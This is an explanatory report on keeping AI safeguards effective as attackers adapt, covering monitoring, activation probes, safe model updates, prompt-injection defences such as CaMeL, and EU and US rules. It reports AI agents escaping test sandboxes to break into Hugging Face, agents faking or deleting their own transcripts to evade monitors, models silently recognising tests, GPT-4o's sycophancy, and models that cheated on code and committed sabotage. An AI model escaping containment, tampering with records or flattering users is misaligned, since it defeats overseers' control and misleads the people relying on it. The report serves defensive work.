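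If none of these signals changes, there may be no attack, or there may be one that they can't detect. A fall in the number of blocked attacks is also ambiguous. The guard classifier in the imaginary service normally blocks 95 of 100 attacks a day. If it blocks only 50, opponents may have lost interest and be sending about 53 a day, or they may still be sending 100 and getting half of them through.

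The more likely the monitor was to raise an alarm during an attack, the more a quiet period should reassure the operator. Suppose the operator initially considers miss rates of 5% and 50% equally likely. If the random audit then finds no missed attacks for ten days, the probability that the rate is 50% falls only to 39%. After 60 such days, it is about 6%. With the risk-weighted audit, one day without finding a missed attack is enough to lower it to about 4%, but only if the risk score still picks out the new attacks.

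The monitor may also be broken or switched off. In 1942, British listening stations reported nothing because their receivers could not detect the Germans' new tone. In July 2026, AI agents taking a cybersecurity test at OpenAI escaped their isolated test environments and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, which hosts AI models. *Unread, Not Unreadable* (Henry, 2026) quotes OpenAI's report, which concluded that its current monitoring system would have alerted its security team more than a day before the break-in, but that system was not running at the time.

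An operator can test a monitor by inserting harmless imitation attacks into live traffic at random times and checking that each one raises an alarm and that someone receives it. Passing this test does not show that the monitor would detect a new evasion, so the operator still needs other signals that fail for different reasons.

### Watching the model's own conduct

A guard classifier's error rates measure only part of alignment. They may stay the same while the language model behind the classifier starts refusing legitimate requests, or while an AI agent breaks rules unprompted. The operator therefore has to monitor the model's behaviour and any resulting harm as well as the classifier's error rates. OpenAI's *Our framework for reporting model misalignment* (September 2026) came with six reports of unexpected or worrying behaviour that the company had seen in its models over the previous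 six months.

*How we detect frontier model misalignment* (OpenAI, 2026) describes how OpenAI monitors its internal agents with four automated layers and a team of people who respond to alarms. The first layer uses activation probes, small classifiers that examine the numbers a model computes internally instead of the text it writes. OpenAI presumably uses probes for this layer because they need little enough compute to run on a great deal of traffic. The next three layers are a model that reviews the agents' work, an agent that investigates, and a further automated investigation. OpenAI tests the whole system on recorded incidents and simulated attacks, and also audits samples of current traffic.

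One weakness of monitors that read text is that the model being monitored may alter the record. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, investigated the Hugging Face incident and found that the agents had researched how to fake, edit or delete their own transcripts. According to Henry, about 7% of the transcripts METR evaluated contained successful alterations. All were small, but METR could not rule out that it had missed better ones.

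A model may also write down less of its reasoning without trying to hide it. *Interpretability team priorities update* (Lindsey, 2026) reports that Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing out the steps. OpenAI has also found GPT-6 Astra's written reasoning harder to monitor than GPT-5.6 Sol's. An unchanged monitor that reads this reasoning could therefore become less effective with each new model.

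Anthropic's interpretability team is working on monitors that read a model's activations directly. *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues, 2026) describes one of the team's tools, which trains two copies of a language model together. The first turns a set of activations into a written description, and the second tries to reconstruct the activations from that description alone. The better the reconstruction, the more information the description must contain. Before Anthropic released Claude Opus 4.6, the tool revealed cases in which the model recognised that it was being tested but did not say so. This matters for scheduled test attacks, because a model that recognises a test may behave differently in real use.

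The training rewards accurate reconstruction rather than truthful descriptions, so a description can sound plausible and still be wrong. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues therefore confirmed their findings with other methods. Anthropic does not yet consider monitors that read activations reliable enough to be its main defence, according to 新浪网's *深度解读｜Anthropic可解释性研究转向* (2026), a Chinese article on the change of direction in Anthropic's interpretability research. These monitors already help find problems that text-based monitoring may miss.

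Britain's AI Security Institute wrote in its *Technical primer* (December 2026) that many monitoring techniques are new, that their limits are poorly understood, and that some of the most useful ones could get worse as AI develops. OpenAI's *How we measure alignment* (2026) combines fixed tests, monitoring and adversarial audits, in which testers try to make the model misbehave, because each method has weaknesses.

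Leading laboratories already use activation probes, but the two systems covered in the January 2026 review of papers target misuse by people. They do not address whether a model could learn to evade the probes during reinforcement learning, in which it practises tasks and receives rewards for good results. If a developer penalised the model whenever a probe raised an alarm, the model might learn to misbehave without triggering the probe.

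## Updating a model without losing its alignment

Once monitoring reveals an evasion, more attacks get through each day until the model is fixed. But a rushed fix can also change behaviour that nobody meant to change. Training adjusts parameters that a model uses for many purposes, so teaching it to refuse one kind of request can alter its answers to others. In McFadden and colleagues' tests, routine monthly updates undid part of the malware detectors' protection against attack. More can go wrong when updating a language model, because its alignment includes honesty towards users as well as refusing dangerous requests.

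### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

In April 2025 OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, a model behind ChatGPT, and withdrew it within days because the new version was sycophantic. It flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and encouraged impulsive decisions. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) explains that the update combined several changes, each of which had looked beneficial on its own. One change rewarded the model during training for the kind of replies that users marked with a thumbs-up. OpenAI believes that together the changes weakened the main reward signal, which had been holding sycophancy in check.

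The update did well in automated tests, and the small group of users who tried it liked it. Some expert testers said the model felt slightly off, but OpenAI had no pre-release test for sycophancy and trusted the positive results. It completed the release on Friday 25 April. By Sunday the problem was clear, and that night OpenAI changed the system prompt, the standing instructions the model receives with every conversation. It started restoring the previous version on Monday and finished about 24 hours later.

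Nothing in this account suggests that OpenAI was hurrying to stop an attack. An urgent patch with less testing would presumably carry more risk. The trial also measured what users preferred, and people can prefer a model that serves them worse. OpenAI has since added tests for sycophancy and says it will block a release over doubts about the model's behaviour, even if its metrics are good.

### Safety lost through fine-tuning

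Fine-tuning, which means training a finished model further on a smaller dataset, can weaken its safety training. Qi, Zeng and colleagues (2023), in *Fine-tuning Aligned Language Models Compromises Safety*, tested Llama-2 and GPT-3.5 Turbo on 330 harmful requests before and after fine-tuning. Fine-tuning on a handful of harmful examples removed most of the models' safeguards. Ordinary datasets also weakened them, though less. One explanation, which *From Parameter Dynamics to Risk Scoring* (2026) reviews, is that safety training mainly affects the first few words of a reply and a small share of the model's parameters, so a little further training can undo it.

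Later studies found that training can have side effects unrelated to its subject. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (Kaplan, 2026) describes models that learned to write insecure code and then gave misaligned answers to unrelated questions. Another model learned to cheat on coding tasks and later committed sabotage in tests. Further safety training made that model look aligned in chat, but it still misbehaved when it worked as an agent. A developer who patches a model and then repeats only the chat tests could miss similar misbehavior.

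Such changes can be hard to find because they affect few answers. In one study that Kaplan cites, training on insecure code raised the rate of misaligned answers from 0.07% to 0.68%. At the higher rate, a test with 200 questions would have about a one-in-four chance of finding no misaligned answers.

Kaplan's experiments measure how small a change a test can detect. Kaplan first compared two sets of answers from one unchanged model to see how much the scores varied by chance. Kaplan then fine-tuned copies of two small models on medical advice, varying the share that was subtly harmful. Training on harmful advice made the models more likely to expand their own resources and comply with dangerous requests. In a preliminary run, the overall score for seven kinds of behaviour stayed the same because the changes were concentrated in a few of them.

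One of the models could reason step by step before answering. Even when three-quarters of its training data was harmful, its answers looked no worse than those of a copy trained on correct advice. But with its reasoning switched off, it behaved worse as the harmful share grew. Operators often shorten or disable reasoning to save money, so a model could pass tests with reasoning on and then misbehave once deployed. Kaplan recommends testing with reasoning both on and off. The experiments used deliberately harmful data, so they do not show how often ordinary updates cause this drift.

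Commercial models can also become easier to attack from one generation to the next. *Alignment Drift in Multimodal LLMs* (Ford, Van Doren and Dix, 2026) tested two generations of four model families with the same 726 hostile prompts. The share of prompts that drew a harmful reply rose from under 3% for Claude Sonnet 3.5 to about 20% for Claude Sonnet 4.5, and from about 5% for GPT-4o to 27% for GPT-5. It fell for Mistral's Pixtral models. The paper's summary puts the two increases at only 10 and 8 percentage points, so the direction is more reliable than the size. The newer Claude and GPT models also refused outright less often, which gave the human raters more text to judge. These were new models rather than patches to existing ones, but an operator who switches to a newer model can't assume it is at least as safe.

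### Three layers that change at different speeds

An operator can often stop an attack without retraining the main model. Most services have at least three layers that it can change separately:

| Layer | Time to change | What it can fix | What needs retesting |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rules, account limits and system prompt | Hours | Known texts, addresses and accounts, and some of the model's manner | False alarms among legitimate users |
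| Guard classifier | About a day | Kinds of attack for which there are examples | Old and new threats, and harmless requests that resemble them |
| Main model | Weeks to months | The model's own conduct | Refusals, honesty, usefulness and work as an agent |

The times are approximate. OpenAI changed GPT-4o's system prompt the same day it decided the model was misbehaving. Sangfor needs 16 to 24 hours to update its guard classifier after finding a failure. GPT-4o received five major updates in roughly its first year, or about one every ten weeks.

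A quick, weak fix can limit the damage while staff prepare a better one. Suppose the operator adds a rule two hours after noticing an evasion, opponents get round the rule 12 hours after that, and an updated guard classifier arrives 24 hours after the evasion was noticed. The evasion then works for the first 2 hours and the last 10, instead of all 24.

Some faults need a fix before the main model's next update, but a layer that can be updated sooner, such as a guard classifier, can't fix all of them. A guard classifier can block a harmful reply, but it can't make the model behind it more honest. The layers also affect one another. If a guard classifier was trained on the old model's replies, the operator has to retest it when a new model writes differently.

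### Checks on the training data

*Continual Safety Alignment via Gradient-Based Sample Selection* (2026) tries to prevent damage before training starts by leaving out examples with large gradients, which it found tend to cause the loss of safety. An example's gradient is the change it would make to the model's parameters. The developer can choose how much new learning to give up for more protection.

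Leaving out examples with large gradients seems better suited to routine training of the main model than to an urgent patch, because an unfamiliar attack may well produce a large gradient, and excluding it would defeat the purpose of the update. Sangfor deliberately keeps the examples that its classifier gets wrong. Checking labels does not stop every kind of poisoning either, as the staged contests showed.

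### Comparing a candidate with the model in service

After training, the developer has a candidate and has to decide whether it should replace the current model. *RADE* (2026) recommends testing every update on a permanent set of requests, which shows whether old abilities have survived, and on a fresh set that reflects recent changes. It also proposes a simple measure of how much an update has changed a system's decisions:

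D = the share of requests for which the old and new versions choose different outcomes.

An outcome is what the model does with a request, such as answering it, refusing it or passing it to a person. Suppose that, out of 10,000 saved requests, a new version answers 60 that the old one refused and refuses 40 that the old one answered. D, the share of requests whose outcome changed, is then 1%, although the number of refusals has fallen by only 20. Comparing refusal rates would hide most of these changes, while calculating D identifies the 100 requests that staff should read. But D ignores what the answers say, so it would be zero for a sycophantic new version if every request had the same outcome as before.

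Fernández-Barrios, Pastor-López and colleagues (2026), in *Candidate Comparability Before Promotion*, studied the decision to replace a network intrusion detector. They argue that a drift alarm justifies training a candidate replacement but not deploying it. At the time of the decision, how much the current detector had deteriorated predicted the value of an update, but the drift alarm's score did not.

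Balanced accuracy is the average of the share of attacks caught and the share of harmless traffic allowed through. When the traffic had not changed, replacing the detector with candidates trained on a quarter as much data lowered balanced accuracy by 0.2 to 1.7 points. When the candidates had as much training data as the original detector, the average loss disappeared. A quick update trained on the few examples available could therefore do worse than the model it replaces.

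A simple safeguard is to compare the current model with its candidate replacement on 32 newly labelled connections and keep the current model if the candidate does worse. This helped when candidates had less training data than the current model, but brought no average benefit when they had as much. The next table shows results on recorded traffic in its original order. The strictest check required statistical evidence that the candidate was better, and used many more labels.

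| Training and test traffic | Balanced accuracy, no updates | Gain, always replacing | Gain, 32-label check | Gain, strictest check |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CICIDS2017, Wednesday then Friday | 51.8% | 35.3 | 27.6 | 0.9 |
| CICIDS2017, Thursday then Friday | 49.0% | 36.1 | 27.7 | 1.6 |
| UNSW-NB15, first 20% then the rest | 82.9% | 8.4 | 9.9 | 10.8 |
| UNSW-NB15, first 40% then the rest | 84.2% | 7.6 | 8.4 | 6.9 |

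When new attacks had reduced a detector to little better than guessing, caution about replacing it did more harm than good. When the detector still worked fairly well, using the 32-label check did slightly better than replacing the detector every time. An operator should therefore require less evidence for an update when the current model has clearly failed.

Such a small check can reveal a badly broken candidate but not a slight decline. With 16 attacks and 16 harmless connections, one changed decision moves balanced accuracy by 3.1 points. When attacks made up 1% of traffic, about two-thirds of random samples of 32 connections contained no attack. Fernández-Barrios and colleagues also assume that nobody tampers with the candidate's training data or the comparison sample.

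### Staged release, rollback and reduced modes

A staged release gives the update to a small share of users before everyone else, as Twitter did when it suspended fake accounts in growing batches. But it also delays the fix, because the rest of the traffic still goes to the version that opponents can evade. Suppose the imaginary service with a million requests a day releases an update that causes a serious new failure once in 10,000 requests. If 1% of traffic goes to the new version, it takes three days to reach a 95% chance that the failure will occur at least once. At 10% of traffic, it takes seven hours.

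One compromise is to release urgent guard updates quickly and new main models slowly. A faulty guard mostly blocks too much or too little, which can show up in error rates within hours, but a fault in the main model may be as subtle as excessive agreement.

Rolling back a bad update limits the harm if the old version is still available and compatible with the rest of the system. OpenAI could go back to the earlier GPT-4o because the fault was in the new version. But a rollback also restores any weaknesses the update fixed, and opponents remember how to exploit them. Keeping security fixes in a separate rule or guard classifier lets the operator roll back the model without undoing those fixes.

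If no fix is ready, the operator can switch to a reduced mode. It might turn off the affected feature, require a person's approval for risky actions, or serve only established customers. Suppose each day 40 of the 50 attacks that get past the imaginary service's defenses use one feature, which also handles 20,000 harmless requests. Turning it off would block 500 harmless requests for every attack. That may be reasonable if each attack could empty a bank account, but not if it only delivers spam.

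A reduced mode can't last long when people depend on the service, as the Israeli air force found near the Suez Canal in 1973. Opponents may also attack just to force a shutdown, so the operator should decide in advance how much evidence it needs to start the reduced mode and when to end it.

### Slowing the opponent

An operator that cannot respond any faster can try to slow its opponents' adaptation, for example by giving them less feedback. It can hide the classifier's scores, or suspend accounts in batches so that opponents cannot tell which request exposed them. Hiding scores alone may achieve little, because in McFadden and colleagues' tests, attackers who learned only whether each attempt had passed still got 94% of malware past detectors that had no special protection. Less feedback also makes it harder for legitimate users to challenge a mistake.

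Raising the cost of each attempt has a more predictable effect. The attacker in those tests needed an average of 7.4 attempts per app. If every attempt used up an account, an evasion would cost about 30 cents at the four cents that Twitter accounts once cost, or $37 at $5 per account. A state could easily afford $37, but that price could ruin a business that earns a few cents per victim. Stricter sign-up checks also place some of this burden on honest users.

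A randomised defence makes it harder to predict which classifier will judge a request. Suppose an operator has two guard classifiers with different weaknesses and picks one at random each time. An evasion that beats only one of them works half the time, so an opponent who can retry without penalty needs two attempts on average. Running both classifiers on every request would block the evasion but require more computing and cause more false alarms. Random choice is therefore most useful when failed attempts carry a heavy penalty for the opponent or when running every classifier would take more computing than the operator can spare.

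An operator can also hold a classifier in reserve, as Britain held back Window. It could run silently on live traffic and record what it would have blocked. Opponents would get no feedback from it, and the operator would learn when the main classifier was failing. But the operator would knowingly let some attacks through to protect the secret, which is hard to justify if one successful attack could cause serious harm.

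### Limiting what a deceived model can do

Some designs protect a system even when nobody recognises the attack. They matter most for AI agents, which can send e-mail, make payments or change files. In an indirect prompt injection, an attacker hides instructions in material that an agent will read, such as a web page, and the agent may follow them as though they came from its user.

CaMeL, a design that Debenedetti and colleagues published in 2025, separates planning from reading. *CaMeLoT* (2026) explains how the parts fit together. If a user asks an assistant to summarise meeting notes and send the summary to a colleague, a planning model receives the request but not the notes. It writes a short program that finds the notes, has them summarised and sends the result. Another model reads the notes and writes the summary but has no access to tools. Hidden instructions in the notes might distort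 the summary, but they can't add a step that sends it to a stranger.

An attacker could still try to change the data that the program uses, such as an address taken from the notes. CaMeL therefore records where each piece of data came from and who may read it. Before each action, ordinary code checks these records against the operator's policies and allows or blocks the action. Rewording an instruction doesn't help an attacker if the design never lets that instruction determine an action, so this part of the defence needs no retraining.

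The protection makes the agent less useful. *Prompt Injection 2.0* (2025) reports that CaMeL completed 77% of the tasks in AgentDojo, a set of tests for agents, while an undefended system completed 84%. When *The LLMbda Calculus* (2026) reran CaMeL with its policy checks on, CaMeL blocked every attack, but its usefulness collapsed. With the checks off, CaMeL still separated planning from reading, but 138 of 141 injections succeeded in one group of tests with one model.

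The guarantee also depends on how agents are connected. In *Can CaMeLs Talk?*, Peters-Gill, Semler and colleagues (2026) connected several agents that each used CaMeL without policy checks. Text that one agent had treated as untrusted could reach another as part of its instructions, and the second agent then obeyed it. The researchers fixed this by sending instructions and untrusted data between agents through separate channels. In their tests, 12.9% of attacks succeeded without CaMeL, 0.2% when each agent used it independently, and none with the separate channels. The system with separate channels completed fewer tasks, although the loss was modest for the strongest models.

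CaMeL assumes the user is trustworthy. It cannot stop a user who asks for help with a crime, because that request is the instruction the system protects. It also doesn't help if the user tells the agent to obey whatever a document says. Operators still need safety training and guard classifiers for these cases.

### Whether patching is enough

Ming and colleagues make the strongest practical case for fast patching. They argue that the pace of Sangfor's updates used to depend on engineering work, but now depends on how quickly threats appear and how quickly updates pass release review. Piet and colleagues also favour frequent updates to a separate classifier. However, neither study let opponents search for a way past each new version.

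Nasr, Carlini and colleagues found that most of the published defences they tested failed once attackers adapted. Peters-Gill and colleagues argue that filters and safety training generally depend on learned behaviour and so give no firm guarantee. A patch may stop every known attack and still leave the model vulnerable to attacks that nobody has found yet.

How much this matters depends on the harm that one successful attack can do. A spam filter can tolerate an evasion that works 9% of the time, as in the earlier example of a 10-day opponent and a one-day fix. But an opponent who attacks on ten randomly chosen days would have a 61% chance of at least one success, and one who knows when the evasion works can wait until then. The operator therefore needs limits on irreversible actions, such as large payments, that hold even when the model is wrong. Such limits may not be available for harmful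 text, because the same model has to read the request and write the answer. In that case, fast patching is still necessary, though it can't remove the risk.

### What official rules require after an update

The European Union's AI Act sets its strictest requirements for "high-risk" systems, such as those that screen job applicants. Their providers must collect and analyse data on how the systems perform after release (post-market monitoring). They must also repeat the official assessment after a "substantial modification", meaning a change that was not foreseen in the original assessment and that affects the system's compliance or alters its purpose.

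In July 2026, the EU postponed the AI Act's main requirements for high-risk systems. According to *Digital omnibus on artificial intelligence*, a guide from the Slovenian regulator AKOS, they will apply from 2 December 2027 to systems in listed fields such as employment, and from 2 August 2028 to AI in regulated products such as medical devices. The article on post-market monitoring is in a different chapter but covers the same systems, so it presumably has little effect before those dates. Osborne Clarke's *AI Act Redline Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), a copy of the amended text, shows that the Act excludes systems used only for military, defence or national security purposes.

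It is not always clear which updates count as substantial. *Evolving AI Systems under the AI Act* (2026), from the Brussels think tank CERRE, gives routine retraining on fresh data and a switch to a newer underlying model as uncertain cases. A change the provider described in advance probably does not require a new assessment, so a provider could set out how it will retrain a classifier, which tests each version must pass and how far its behaviour may change. Apple and Microsoft, which would benefit from flexible rules, are among the supporters of CERRE's series, though the author alone is responsible for the paper's conclusions. The Commission has to issue guidelines on what counts as substantial and was still preparing them in June.

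CERRE also describes a hospital where one system estimates patients' risk before surgery and another uses that estimate to set its alarms. Improving the first system could make the second less reliable, even if the second is unchanged and the update follows an approved plan. A guard classifier and the model behind it can affect each other in the same way, so permission to update one does not show that the two are still safe together.

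Most spam filters, malware detectors and guard classifiers are probably not high-risk systems on their own, and the Act's high-risk list explicitly excludes fraud detection from its entry on credit scoring. But a guard classifier inside a recruitment tool could be part of a system that the provider has to reassess.

A new ban in the EU AI Act puts pressure on providers to update their models. Since 2 December 2026, the Act has prohibited certain AI systems that produce child sexual abuse material or sexual images of real people without their consent. The ban covers general image generators if such images are foreseeable and the provider lacks adequate safeguards. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) says providers should take reasonable corrective measures when people get round those safeguards, but its explanation of the ban sets no deadline for doing so.

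US Defense Department Directive 3000.09, reissued in January 2023, requires new testing when an autonomous or semi-autonomous weapon system changes after its initial operational tests. Regression tests must confirm that critical safety features still work, using automated tools where feasible. The directive sets no fixed waiting period, so the speed of an update depends largely on how quickly the tests can run. Testing can be the slowest part of the process, as the F-35 programme showed. A weapon that retrained itself in flight would be very hard to reconcile with the testing requirement.

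The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) can approve some changes to a medical device before the company makes them. In a predetermined change control plan, the company describes the intended changes, how it will develop and test them, and their risks. Once the FDA approves the plan, the company can make those changes without a new application. This allows quick retraining within known limits, but a company cannot describe an evasion that nobody has discovered.

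Plans under the EU and FDA rules therefore suit repeated updates of a familiar kind better than a new type of defence. A provider whose opponents adapt within days would have to get its update process approved well before an attack. It could include in the same plan a reduced mode for attacks that require a change the plan does not cover.
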